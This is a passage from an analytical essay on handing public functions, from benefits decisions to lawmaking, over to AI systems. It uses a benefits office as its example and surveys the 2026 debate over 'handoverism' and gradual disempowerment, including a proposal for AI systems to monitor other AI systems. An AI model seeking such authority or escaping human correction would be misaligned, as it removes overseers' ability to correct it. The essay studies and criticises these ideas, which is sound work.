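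Time spent per case is the easiest measure of whether an office's reviewers are still reviewing, but it means little until the office compares it with the time a proper check takes. In Los Angeles, court staff spent an average of four minutes on each default judgment. The law students who audited the same kind of file for Worledge and colleagues took 14.1 minutes. Experienced staff should be faster than students, but probably not three and a half times faster on a 55-page file. Time pressure can also make errors bigger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, participants abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without a time limit, but their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

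The override rate is the share of results that reviewers change. A low rate is hard to interpret, as Justice Kagan noted in the phone-fund case, but an independent audit helps. If the audit finds that 5% of the machine's results are wrong, and officers change only 0.2% of them, the officers can't be correcting more than 4% of the errors. A high rate isn't reassuring either, because the caseworkers in Los Angeles rejected many suggestions and were often wrong to do so. A more informative test is whether the rate rises when the machine gets worse, for instance after a faulty update. If officers change the same share of results in a bad month as in a good one, they are probably not responding to the contents of the files.

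The most direct test is to slip files with known mistakes into the officers' work, with a safeguard so that the results never reach a claimant, and count how many mistakes the officers catch. If they catch 80 out of 200, c is around 40%, give or take seven percentage points. The office also has to measure w, by having someone else re-examine the sound results that officers overturned. This takes far more files when the machine is accurate. If the machine errs in 1% of files and officers catch 40% of those errors, review breaks even when officers spoil 0.4% of sound results. That is four in every 1,000, and chance alone could easily turn four into two or seven, so the office would need many thousands of files to learn whether review does more good than harm.

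The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Officers who catch every arithmetic mistake may still not notice that the software never opened a document, or that a rule was wrong from the start. A test that planted only arithmetic mistakes would not have revealed the flaw in Robodebt's method.

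## Why an argument for handing over one function can extend to all functions

A benefits office might drop human review because its software has become accurate enough. That reason isn't specific to benefits, so somebody can also apply it to courts, ministries and parliaments.

### Two premises and a conclusion

The extension argument runs as follows:

1. A function should go to whoever performs it best by some standard.
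2. AI will perform every function best by that standard.
3. So every function should go to AI.

Line 1 is the merit premise, and line 2 is the capability premise. If both are true, the conclusion follows. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute a premise or show that "best" changes meaning within the argument.

The argument often changes what it means by the "best" decision-maker between its two premises. Suppose the benefits office defines the best decision-maker as the one whose decisions an auditor would most often confirm. The capability premise, that AI will be the best decision-maker, is then a reasonable forecast, and it is probably already true for calculating entitlements. But the merit premise, that the best decision-maker should decide, becomes doubtful, because a claimant may want more from an appeal than a ruling an auditor would confirm. If the office widens the standard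 to cover everything that matters about an appeal, including who has the right to hear it, hardly anyone could object to the merit premise, but no test of accuracy could establish the capability premise. The argument does not support its conclusion if it relies on the narrow standard for one premise and the wide standard for the other.

Economists would object to the merit premise for a different reason. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him, because she could spend that time operating. If computing power is scarce, AI should do the work where its lead over people matters most, and people should do the rest even if they do it worse. But this wouldn't protect the functions that people most want to protect. It might assign writing the rules to AI and sorting the post to people, and it would matter less as computing became cheaper.

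Handing over all the functions may also be unsafe even if handing over any one of them is safe. It may be safe to let software decide hardship requests because people hear the appeals, and safe to let software hear appeals because elected politicians can change the rules. Each judgement assumes that people keep some other function. If the office hands over all six, nobody is left to do the checks that made each step seem safe. A supporter of the extension argument therefore has to show that AI would still perform each function best when people perform none of them, which is much harder than showing it one function at a time.

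### No relevant difference

Philosophers and lawyers have studied this kind of reasoning as the slippery slope, mostly in debates about subjects such as euthanasia and free speech. In *Slippery Slope Arguments* (1992), Douglas Walton distinguished several types, including one that relies on vague words and one based on a predicted chain of events. The extension argument comes in three forms, and a reply that defeats one may not defeat the others.

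In its logical form, the argument is that two cases don't differ in any relevant way, so whoever accepts one must accept the other. People usually offer this as a warning. If letting software decide hardship requests commits us to letting it write laws, and software must not write laws, then it shouldn't decide hardship requests. A supporter of handover can accept the same link but argue that, since letting software decide hardship requests is harmless, we should let it write laws too. Both sides agree that the cases must be treated alike and disagree only about which one is clearer.

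One relevant difference between functions is enough to refute both. A difference is relevant only if it bears on the reason for automating, and many real differences don't. For example, deciding an appeal takes longer than opening an envelope, but that is no reason to keep appeals from being automated. If a claimant has a right to have a person hear her appeal, that would be a relevant difference, since nobody thinks she has a right to have a person open her letter.

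Eric Lode's *Slippery Slope Arguments and Legal Reasoning* (1999) discusses why lawyers have a particular reason to worry about this form of argument. Courts follow precedent, so a judge who allows one case may later have to explain why a similar one is different. Similarly, an office that justifies its first automated decision by saying "the software makes fewer mistakes" gives future managers a precedent for automating every function. Adding the condition that "the facts fully determine the answer" would limit the precedent to function 2.

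### No sharp boundary

Someone making the gradual form of the argument can accept that sorting post differs from hearing appeals, but connects the two by steps too small to object to. At first the software flags a form with no signature. Next it flags a stated rent that looks too high for the area, then suggests asking for proof, then suggests a refusal. After that it refuses unless an officer objects within a week, and finally it refuses without waiting for an officer. If no single step matters, the argument goes, the last arrangement must be as acceptable as the first.

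This is a version of an ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. The mistake is to assume that differences too small to matter individually can't matter when they add up.

Two categories can differ even when the boundary between them is vague. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult, but a five-year-old is clearly a child. Legislatures set an exact voting age, knowing that someone a day younger is no less fit to vote. Choosing 18 over 17 or 19 is somewhat arbitrary, but there is still a good reason to have a minimum age. A benefits office could likewise set an exact rule that software may suggest refusing a claim but may never issue the refusal.

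The gradual form of the argument is still useful, but only as a warning about how people make decisions. An office that compares each proposal only with last year's practice can end up handing over every function without ever deciding to. It would notice how much had changed if it compared each proposal with its original practice.

### One step makes the next likelier

The causal form is a prediction. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh asked how taking a step that someone may like could make other people more likely to take a later step that person opposes. He found several mechanisms, none of which depends on bad reasoning.

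Some first steps make the next one cheaper. In one of Volokh's examples, a city installs street cameras to help solve crimes. Once it has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition costs much less. Similarly, if a benefits office has made all its files machine-readable so that software can calculate entitlements, it can extend the software to hardship requests at little extra cost.

A first step can also change attitudes, because many people take legality as evidence that something is right. Small changes attract little opposition, since few people will put much time into fighting them. Demands for equal treatment can also lead to further delegation. If most claimants get an answer from the software in two minutes, those who wait six weeks for an officer will ask why they can't have the same service.

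Competition is another mechanism. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions that resist replacing people with AI will lose out to those that don't, so people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing it.

A long chain of steps is less likely to reach its end than people tend to feel it is. After function 1 is automated, automating the other five takes five more steps. If each step has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% per step, it is about 77%. The result depends heavily on the estimate for each step, which people who predict a slide seldom give. They may still be right to worry about a 33% chance of something irreversible.

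The causal form is a prediction about what people will do, so it is refuted by evidence about behaviour. For example, airliners have flown on autopilot for decades, and airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit, partly because regulators require it. Finding a relevant difference between two functions doesn't refute the prediction, because people may notice the difference and hand over the second function anyway. Even if the prediction is correct, it doesn't show that handing over the later functions would be right.

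### Alexander's case for handover

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander published *Against Against Handover*, a defence of handing power to AI that many critics of the idea targeted. According to *AI*, a newsletter article about the dispute (Parekh, 2026), Alexander distinguishes two views. Successionism holds that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone who works on AI safety opposes it. Handoverism puts human interests first but holds that the best way to serve them may be to give control to aligned AI systems, which reliably share human goals. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

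The argument moves from automated rubbish collection to automated legislators by treating the state as a service provider. If a city may use machines to collect rubbish because they do it better, and lawmaking is another service the state provides, then machines should also make the laws if they do that better.

The comparison overlooks that a service provider takes instructions from its customers, and that lawmaking is one way citizens decide what those instructions are. They can ask for more frequent rubbish collections and vote out a council that refuses. If the legislators are machines that nobody can vote out, it is unclear who gives the instructions. Alexander's side could answer that a very capable AI would know what citizens want more accurately than elections can show. That may be true, but a city can automate its rubbish collection without accepting that claim.

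Alexander describes five versions of handover, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Kemalist officers in Turkey saw themselves as guardians of the secular republic and removed elected governments that they thought endangered it, but otherwise left ordinary lawmaking to politicians. In political theory, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. "President Claude" puts a single system, Anthropic's Claude, in the office of president, while "Parliament of Angels" suggests an assembly. Someone could accept an AI guardian with narrow powers and reject an AI that makes every law, because the guardian would leave most of politics to people.

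In the fifth version, people keep only what the AI chooses to leave them. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Alexander's condition for this version, which is that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. Alexander would then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Most of the difficulty is in that condition. A fully aligned AI would presumably return power to people who had good reason to want it back, so the handover would do little harm. But if people were mistaken about the alignment, they would have given up the means of correcting the mistake. In the benefits office example, granting the request would hand over function 6 along with everything else.

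An essay in Forethought's newsletter goes further than Alexander on the merit premise. It argues for handing off to philosophically reflective AIs because they are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to cause a moral catastrophe. It answers the worry that this would disenfranchise people by arguing that the default course would disenfranchise far more beings, including digital minds. This reply works only if digital minds can have interests that matter morally, which is disputed. The essay also suggests that handing off could simply mean giving AIs basic political rights. AIs that vote alongside people would have much less power than Alexander's god, at least until they outnumbered human voters.

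### Self-determination and consent

In her reply, published on 11 November, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory. He didn't want humanity to lose control, but he could see no other outcome after superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), and he feared extinction more than losing control.

Teslo rejects the merit premise because even a comfortable life under a benevolent AI would leave people unable to choose their civilisation's direction. She can't see what democracy would mean in such a world or where most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts the capability premise, since she questions whether anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. The two objections are independent, because better methods for checking AI systems might remove the doubt about benevolence without restoring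 self-determination.

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) supports the point about consent with a survey. The polling firm Blue Rose Research presented Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia to slightly more than 2,000 Americans, who didn't find them desirable. This is good evidence that handover would lack consent in the United States today, but it can't support a lasting limit, because opinion may change. An objection based only on consent would disappear if a large majority voted for handover. Teslo's appeal to self-determination is more durable, because a single vote would bind people born too late to take part.

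In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Jack Despain Zhou disputes that there is a standard for judging which ruler is best. He argues that every person and every group is a coalition of competing wills, so nobody has one coherent set of wishes that a ruler could carry out. He thinks any settlement would leave some people as permanent losers who would be right to reject it, and he withholds his own consent.

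If Zhou is right, the extension argument fails at its first line, because "best" has no single meaning for functions like writing laws. But human governments also rule people who want incompatible things, and few people conclude that nobody may govern. The losers of an election can organise and win the next one, so his argument is most convincing against permanent rule, by AI or by anyone else, and less convincing against an AI system that a legislature could dismiss. It has little effect on functions 1 and 2, where people agree on what a good result is.

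Others deny the capability premise. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Rohilla Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people in every area, would not necessarily lead to a bureaucracy without humans. This is the most convenient premise to deny because it avoids any argument about values. It is also the riskiest, because someone who opposes handover only on the grounds that AI can't yet run an institution will have to drop that opposition if AI becomes able to run one.

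### Ball and the silent consensus

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, objected to the causal form. In a lecture at Harvard in October, he attacked what he called the industry's "silent consensus", the belief that people are bound to lose their leading role in society to AI. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

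According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people hold the view that AI will sideline humans because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. He wants people to use AI to extend their own abilities, and he thinks the industry lacks a positive vision of its future institutions.

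The distinction between inevitable and good is useful, because a person who has stopped looking for alternatives can slip from one to the other. Ball's evidence is weaker. He argued that if believers in the consensus had heard five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This shows that they overestimated the speed of change, but slow change can still lead to the same outcome. Employment is also a poor measure of who decides, since an officer who approves whatever the software suggests still has a job.

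Ball conceded that he might be wrong, and said that people might have to abandon many of liberalism's basic principles if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors. His confidence that people can stay in charge therefore depends partly on how well AI companies perform. But he also said that he rejects "the forfeiture of human primacy". In doing so he denies the merit premise, and that denial wouldn't depend on how AI companies perform. He would need to rely on it if the labour market changed.

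### What Axios reported and how Amodei answered

On 25 November, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that rival executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Critics called this a slippery slope to forfeiting free will.

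The report also included remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he had imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to human scientists, and described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps based on human values. Mills also included evidence on the other side. Amodei had said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, and a spokesperson said that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

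Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will. He said that society should not trade away its legitimacy or self-determination for more efficiency or security. He compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, arguing that people shouldn't give up governing themselves even if a single ruler decided faster.

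He also said that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Automating these tasks could save lives or bring economic gains, though he thought companies might have to slow down or stop if automation caused severe job losses, or if AI built its own successors without adequate supervision. Axios stood by its report.

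So Amodei accepts the merit premise for many tasks, at least where the side effects are tolerable, but denies it for government. Mills says supporters of handover argue from self-driving cars that once statistics show machines drive more safely, people should drive far less, if at all. Amodei's position is coherent and answers this argument, because someone can agree about driving and still think that a more efficient government needs the consent of the people it governs.

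Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh lists the co-founder Tom Brown among those who expect a "handoff". But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz checked Amodei's reply against his earlier public statements and concluded in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that it matched them. The closest he found to a contradiction was a 2023 company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval.

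The remark about distributing resources is the hardest to fit with Amodei's distinction, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered it as one possible future, not a plan. His colleagues' views are evidence about the company, but they don't show that he is insincere.

Amodei's rivals gave fewer reasons. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In September he had told the UN Security Council that autonomous systems could make decisions "that people no longer understand or control", which is a reason to doubt that people could supervise such systems. He also wants people to have agency over the future, which counts against the merit premise. Both men reject the conclusion, but neither offered a way to tell which functions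 people may hand to AI.

Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they were themselves automating increasingly complex work. The accusation is partly fair, since a company that sells AI agents while promising human control needs to say which decisions it would not hand over to them. Amodei at least proposed a distinction that people can test.

### Interest rates and livers

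Driving a car is plainly a task, and making a country's laws is plainly governing. Some jobs fit both descriptions.

In Britain the government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee at the Bank of England sets an interest rate to meet it. The committee produces one number on a fixed schedule, for a purpose the government has chosen, so an AI system that did this from start to finish would be completing a task. It would also be changing the mortgage payments and job prospects of millions of people who could not opt out.

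A formula that the economist John Taylor published in 1993 makes it easier to see where the governing happens. In its simplest version, with all figures in per cent, it is:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is how far the economy is producing above or below its normal capacity. If inflation is 4% and output is 2% below capacity, the formula gives an interest rate of 6%. If the weight on the output gap is 1 instead of 0.5, it gives 5%. The right weight can't be calculated, because it depends on how much unemployment people will accept to bring prices under control. Congress has told the US Federal Reserve to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, without saying how much of one to give up for the other.

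Software that applies weights chosen by a committee is doing arithmetic. If it also chooses the weights, it is making policy, even though its output is still one number on the same schedule. Amodei's distinction doesn't separate these two systems, because both complete the same task.

Allocating organs is harder still. Since 2018 Britain has used a computer score to offer livers from deceased donors to many adult patients. The score estimates how much longer each patient would live with a transplant than without one, counting only the next five years. Surgeons can decline the offer. A patient of 30 who stands to gain 40 years and a patient of 65 who stands to gain 10 can each be credited with at most five, and critics have said the scheme disadvantages the young. Extending the window to 20 years would send some livers to different people, so this seemingly technical setting partly determines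 who dies on the waiting list.

Suppose a hospital service replaced the score with an AI system that picked each recipient and learned from the results. If "life-critical" cases should go to AI once it does better, then this decision should go to AI too. But allocating livers differs from driving, because safer cars can reduce the danger for everybody on the road, while a liver that goes to one patient can't go to another. Before anyone can say that the AI allocates livers better, somebody has to decide whether "better" means more lives saved, more years of life, or a fairer chance for people who have lived fewer years.

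In both cases the system completes a task and governs people by doing so. "Task" describes the form of the work and "governing" describes its effect on other people, so a function can be both. Likewise, an appeal at the benefits office is a single case with a beginning and an end, and it is also an exercise of the state's authority over the claimant.

Amodei could repair the distinction between governing and completing a task by adding his other claim that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. An AI system might then calculate the interest rate or rank the patients using weights that accountable people had chosen and could change. That would be a better boundary, but it would mean giving up the idea that life-critical decisions as a class belong to whoever makes them best. Amodei would also need to explain why the accountable people are entitled to choose the weights.

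### Whether opponents have an alternative

Mowshowitz thinks opponents of handover are avoiding the hard part. He considers it uncharitable to charge Amodei with wanting to hand over "some decision-making power", because that has already happened. His own AI coding assistant was making decisions as he wrote. He cares more about what people will do once AI is far more capable than they are, and he thinks the industry has no plan for that. He says every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is either worse than handover or too unstable to last.

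One of Mowshowitz's examples is a proposal by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak for keeping people in control. AI systems would monitor other AI systems, and trustworthy systems would stay far enough ahead that the others couldn't endanger the world. Mowshowitz says that the plan needs a limit on the speed of AI progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. He also quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who writes that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal.

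These arguments take the causal form, and they seriously challenge anyone who builds superintelligence while promising that people will stay in charge. But they don't support the merit premise. If every alternative collapses under competition, people will lose control whether or not they should, and being unable to prevent an outcome isn't the same as agreeing to it. Mowshowitz himself asks for a better plan.

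His exception also shows a weakness in the capability premise, which is that its truth depends partly on what people choose to build. If enough governments agreed to stop the development of such systems, they could in principle keep the premise false, but the competition that makes other plans unstable would also make that agreement hard to keep.

The challenge is much weaker against smaller refusals. A benefits office that keeps people deciding its appeals loses some speed and perhaps some accuracy. But claimants can't take their claims to another office, so no faster competitor can put it out of business. The office therefore has the freedom to stop that Mowshowitz thinks the AI companies lack. A minister who wanted to automate appeals would have to defend the change on its merits.

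## Lines based on what machines lack

Anyone who opposes that minister needs a reason that applies to appeals but not to the post. Many writers have tried to provide one by arguing that a computer lacks something a decision-maker needs, such as judgement, moral motives or the ability to answer for what it does. If they are right, functions that require that quality should stay with people.

Engineers have already reduced some of machines' limitations, such as inaccuracy and the inability to explain a result. Some writers think other limitations are permanent, because no gain in accuracy would give a machine a life that could go badly for it. The test for each proposed line is whether it would still keep the same functions from machines if they were much more capable.

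### Deciding and choosing

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. When his secretary first tried it, she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. He was alarmed that people confided so readily in a simple program. In 1976 he published a book arguing that computers should not do certain tasks, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them".

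Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short guide to his book, explains that deciding is computation, so programmers can ultimately automate it. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take account of non-mathematical factors such as emotions. At the benefits office, computing an entitlement is deciding. Hardship requests, appeals, rule-writing and the choice of what to automate all involve choosing, so Weizenbaum's line would keep functions 3 to 6 for people. In a passage on court rulings quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he granted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct ruling, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

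John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed Weizenbaum's book and called it "moralistic and incoherent". He wrote that using programs as psychotherapists "would be moral if it would cure people". This is the merit premise again, and Weizenbaum must then explain what is wrong with the treatment if the patient gets better.

Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders but does terrible harm. He feared that patients of a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects. He also denied having said that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. He saw no limit to their intelligence, but thought it would always be "alien" to ours in some human matters, because a computer learns from a different experience of the world.

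McCarthy's standard is too narrow if "cure" ignores side effects, but the side effect Weizenbaum feared can be tested. Researchers could ask people who have used chatbots for therapy how they see themselves. If they felt no more like objects than other patients do, the objection would lose much of its force. Weizenbaum's point about alien intelligence is harder to test, and it has weakened since 1976 because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including accounts of winters without heating. Reading about the cold is different from being cold, but a well-paid official who has never been poor also knows about such winters only second-hand.

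Weizenbaum also gave an explicitly temporary reason. He wrote that since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, people ought not "now" to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The distinction between deciding and choosing has no such time limit.

### Machines that nobody controls

Weizenbaum had also complained in 1972 that no human was any longer responsible for the machine's output. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave this worry its usual name. Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions show who is responsible. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

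A machine that learns while it works may leave nobody responsible for what it does. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better engineering won't remove all such failures, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The problem can also arise with a system that has stopped learning, because nobody can work out from a language model's billions of numbers how it will answer a particular letter.

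Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines, so he didn't use the gap to forbid anything. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) classes him among the "fatalists", who think nobody can close the gap, and contrasts them with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope. Calling him a fatalist is a little unfair, because he argued only that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap, and he ended by asking for changes in law and moral practice.

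Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer robots* that armies may not use a weapon if nobody can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He thought a just war requires someone who can be responsible for each death, if only because a soldier's grieving relatives deserve to know who killed him and why. His example was an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons of its own. He ruled out blaming the programmers, who may have warned the army that this could happen and could not have predicted it in any case. He ruled out the commander, who sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. He also ruled out the machine, because punishment has to make the offender suffer and he found it hard to imagine a machine suffering.

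Strictly, this argument excludes none of the benefits office's functions, because the office doesn't kill people deliberately. But a claimant who loses her income might also deserve someone who will answer for it. The argument would then rule out a kind of machine rather than a kind of function. It would apply to any function the office gave to a system nobody controls, even handling the post, since a lost letter can cost her a month's rent. It would not apply to a program that computes entitlements from fixed rules, because the people who wrote and approved the rules control the result.

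Sparrow's objection, unlike one about accuracy, gets stronger as machines improve, because the more independently a system chooses, the less fair it is to blame the people who built or used it.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, proposed "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high rank agrees beforehand to be responsible for whatever the machines do, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. They admitted that this resembles scapegoating, but thought that informed consent makes it fair. They did not endorse the weapons themselves. The director of the benefits office could make the same promise about its software.

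Sparrow had already considered blaming the officer who sends out the weapon, but objected that officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Blaming an officer who has consented to it is fairer, but it may not give the victim what she wants. For example, a claimant who asks why the office refused her doesn't learn the reason when the director resigns.

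*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes being answerable for a decision from being open to blame for it. Someone who is answerable has to justify the decision, and is open to blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse it. The director could explain what the office told the software to aim for and how it tested the results, and still be blameless for an error that nobody could have foreseen. That explanation would probably satisfy a claimant whose payment was £12 short and who has since received the money, but it would not satisfy one who wants to know why her pneumonia didn't count, because the director can explain only the policy. A system that kept a reliable record of its reasons could supply the missing explanation, so this part of the gap may shrink as the technology improves.

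*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". It claims that a system built to maximise a score can't bear responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate the system. But a machine's inability to be responsible doesn't prove that some person is. In an example from Matthias, a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control loses it down a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Matthias thought nobody was responsible, and that society bears the loss in such accidents.

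Finding the right person is also difficult when many people contributed. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) adds a problem of "many things" to this familiar "problem of many hands". A wrong refusal might result from a scanner, a bought-in model and an old database, each with different people behind it. If someone has promised in advance to answer for the decision, the claimant at least has one named person to turn to.

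### Committees and companies

If a function must stay with people because machines leave responsibility gaps, it matters whether people leave them too. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a gap, for people and machines alike, as a case where something goes wrong and no participant is responsible, meaning roughly that no participant could have prevented the outcome. Suppose all three members of an appeal panel wrongly vote to reject a claim. Any member who had switched sides would have been outvoted two to one, so none of them could have prevented the mistake alone, and under this definition none of them is responsible for it.

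*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a more general result by Braham and van Hees about committees that combine their members' views on several criteria, such as whether a claimant is ill and whether she is poor. Responsibility is fragmented when different members are responsible for different parts of the result. If a committee of this kind avoids both fragmentation and gaps in responsibility, one member must be a dictator. A rule against every procedure that fragments responsibility or leaves gaps in it would therefore rule out much ordinary committee work.

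Most people would say that the definition is too strict and that all three panel members share the blame. This is sensible, but it relies on each member being able to explain her own vote. Champagne and Tonkens give a similar answer about companies, which courts punish even though a company can't suffer. They think fines work by hurting the people who stood to gain.

There are also people behind the benefits office's software, though none of them may have considered the claimant's case. That difference is smaller than it seems, because fining a bank for its crimes reduces the pension of someone whose fund owns shares in it, even though she had no control over those crimes. Anyone who accepts the fine can't easily object to holding a director responsible for software if the director, unlike the pensioner, volunteered.

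The responsibility gap is therefore a good reason to attach a condition to handing over any function, but a poor reason to reserve particular ones. Before an office hands over a function, someone with the power to change or stop the system should agree to answer for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold the AI itself accountable when there is no such person, for example when people still trust an AI system to settle disputes after its owner has gone. Legislators gave companies the power to own money and to lose it in court, and they could do the same for an AI system, so its lack of legal accountability need not be permanent.

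### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons would be objectionable even if they always picked lawful targets. They compared such a weapon to a racist or sociopathic soldier who kills only people he may lawfully kill. Armies have reason to be uneasy about him, because he doesn't kill for the reasons that might justify it. A machine can't act for those reasons either, they argued, because that takes something like a belief about what counts as a reason. (They argued separately that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules, which is a better objection to older software than to language models.)

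Their objection covers life-and-death decisions. At the benefits office, these are a hardship request from a pensioner who has pneumonia and no heating, and her appeal if the office refuses. The objection could also apply to decisions about how to distribute benefits and burdens. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, count these among the moral decisions that people will increasingly pass to robots, and think it plausible that robots will lack capacities that such decisions require, such as empathy. If every decision of this kind needs the right motives, functions 3 to 6 all stay with people.

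The pensioner might reply that she needs a boiler and doesn't mind whether the officer approves it out of compassion or to reduce his workload. Landmines raise a similar difficulty. A mine that could tell soldiers from children would be a great improvement on an ordinary one, yet the argument gives an extra reason to oppose it, because it selects whom to kill and an ordinary mine doesn't.

Purves and his colleagues accept this result, but reply that their objection is one reason among several and that better protection for civilians might outweigh it. This makes their view more plausible, but the objection no longer sets a fixed limit on what can be delegated to machines. A more capable system would still lack the right motives, yet using it could be justified if it spared enough lives. In the benefits office, the argument favors an officer over software when the two do about equally well.

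### Outputs that nobody can check

In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), Scott Robbins argues that people should decide which outputs are suitable for a machine before they discuss how to control it, and that evaluations aren't suitable. According to a talk abstract published by Science of Intelligence, he concludes that machines should produce only descriptions. An officer can check a description such as "This account holds £412" against a bank statement, but no document would show whether an evaluation such as "This household deserves help" is correct.

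Robbins's practical reason is that nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates. The office can establish that its software reads 99% of bank statements correctly, but not that it recognises 99% of deserving households. He adds that machines lack the moral agency to evaluate anything, and that people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI can't supply.

His line allows functions 1 and 2 but excludes hardship requests, rule-writing and the choice of what to automate. In an appeal, software could establish when a claimant moved house, but not whether she had a reasonable excuse for reporting the move late, so a person would still have to give the ruling.

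Officers' evaluations are just as hard to score, and the office relies on them anyway. Robbins can answer that an officer is able to state her considerations, but language models can do this too, often fluently. The remaining question is whether the considerations a model states really produced its output. Researchers may learn how to find out, so this part of Robbins's argument could stop applying.

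An office could also avoid the distinction. Suppose 20 officers decide 5,000 old hardship requests, and the office trains software on those decisions to predict how most of the officers would decide a new request. The prediction is a description, because anyone can check it by asking the officers. If the office pays whenever the software predicts a yes, it has automated function 3 without using a machine to evaluate anything.

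Robbins has a good reply, because he also objects to machines changing people's values. After ten years of this, the officers would have retired, and "hardship" would mean whatever the software paid for. The office could prevent that by having officers decide a regular sample of new requests without seeing the prediction. This requirement is much weaker than a ban on evaluations, but it would still apply however much the software improved, because its purpose is to keep people in charge of what "hardship" means.

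### Judgement as something personal

Torrecilla Pinero makes the boldest claim, that moral judgement is "constitutively personal", so nobody can delegate it. He derives this from five axioms: persons differ from things, no procedure can replace practical wisdom, each person is an end, responsibility is part of being a person, and persons can begin something new. He argues that AI may help people deliberate, but that if they delegate the judgement, there is no longer a subject who judges. He offers this to supplement the tracking and tracing conditions for weapons, which reserve no function for people.

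His examples are risk scores in criminal justice and AI-steered decisions about healthcare coverage, which resemble functions 3 and 4. Writing rules and deciding what to automate require moral judgement too, so his line also keeps four functions for people, though AI may assist with all four.

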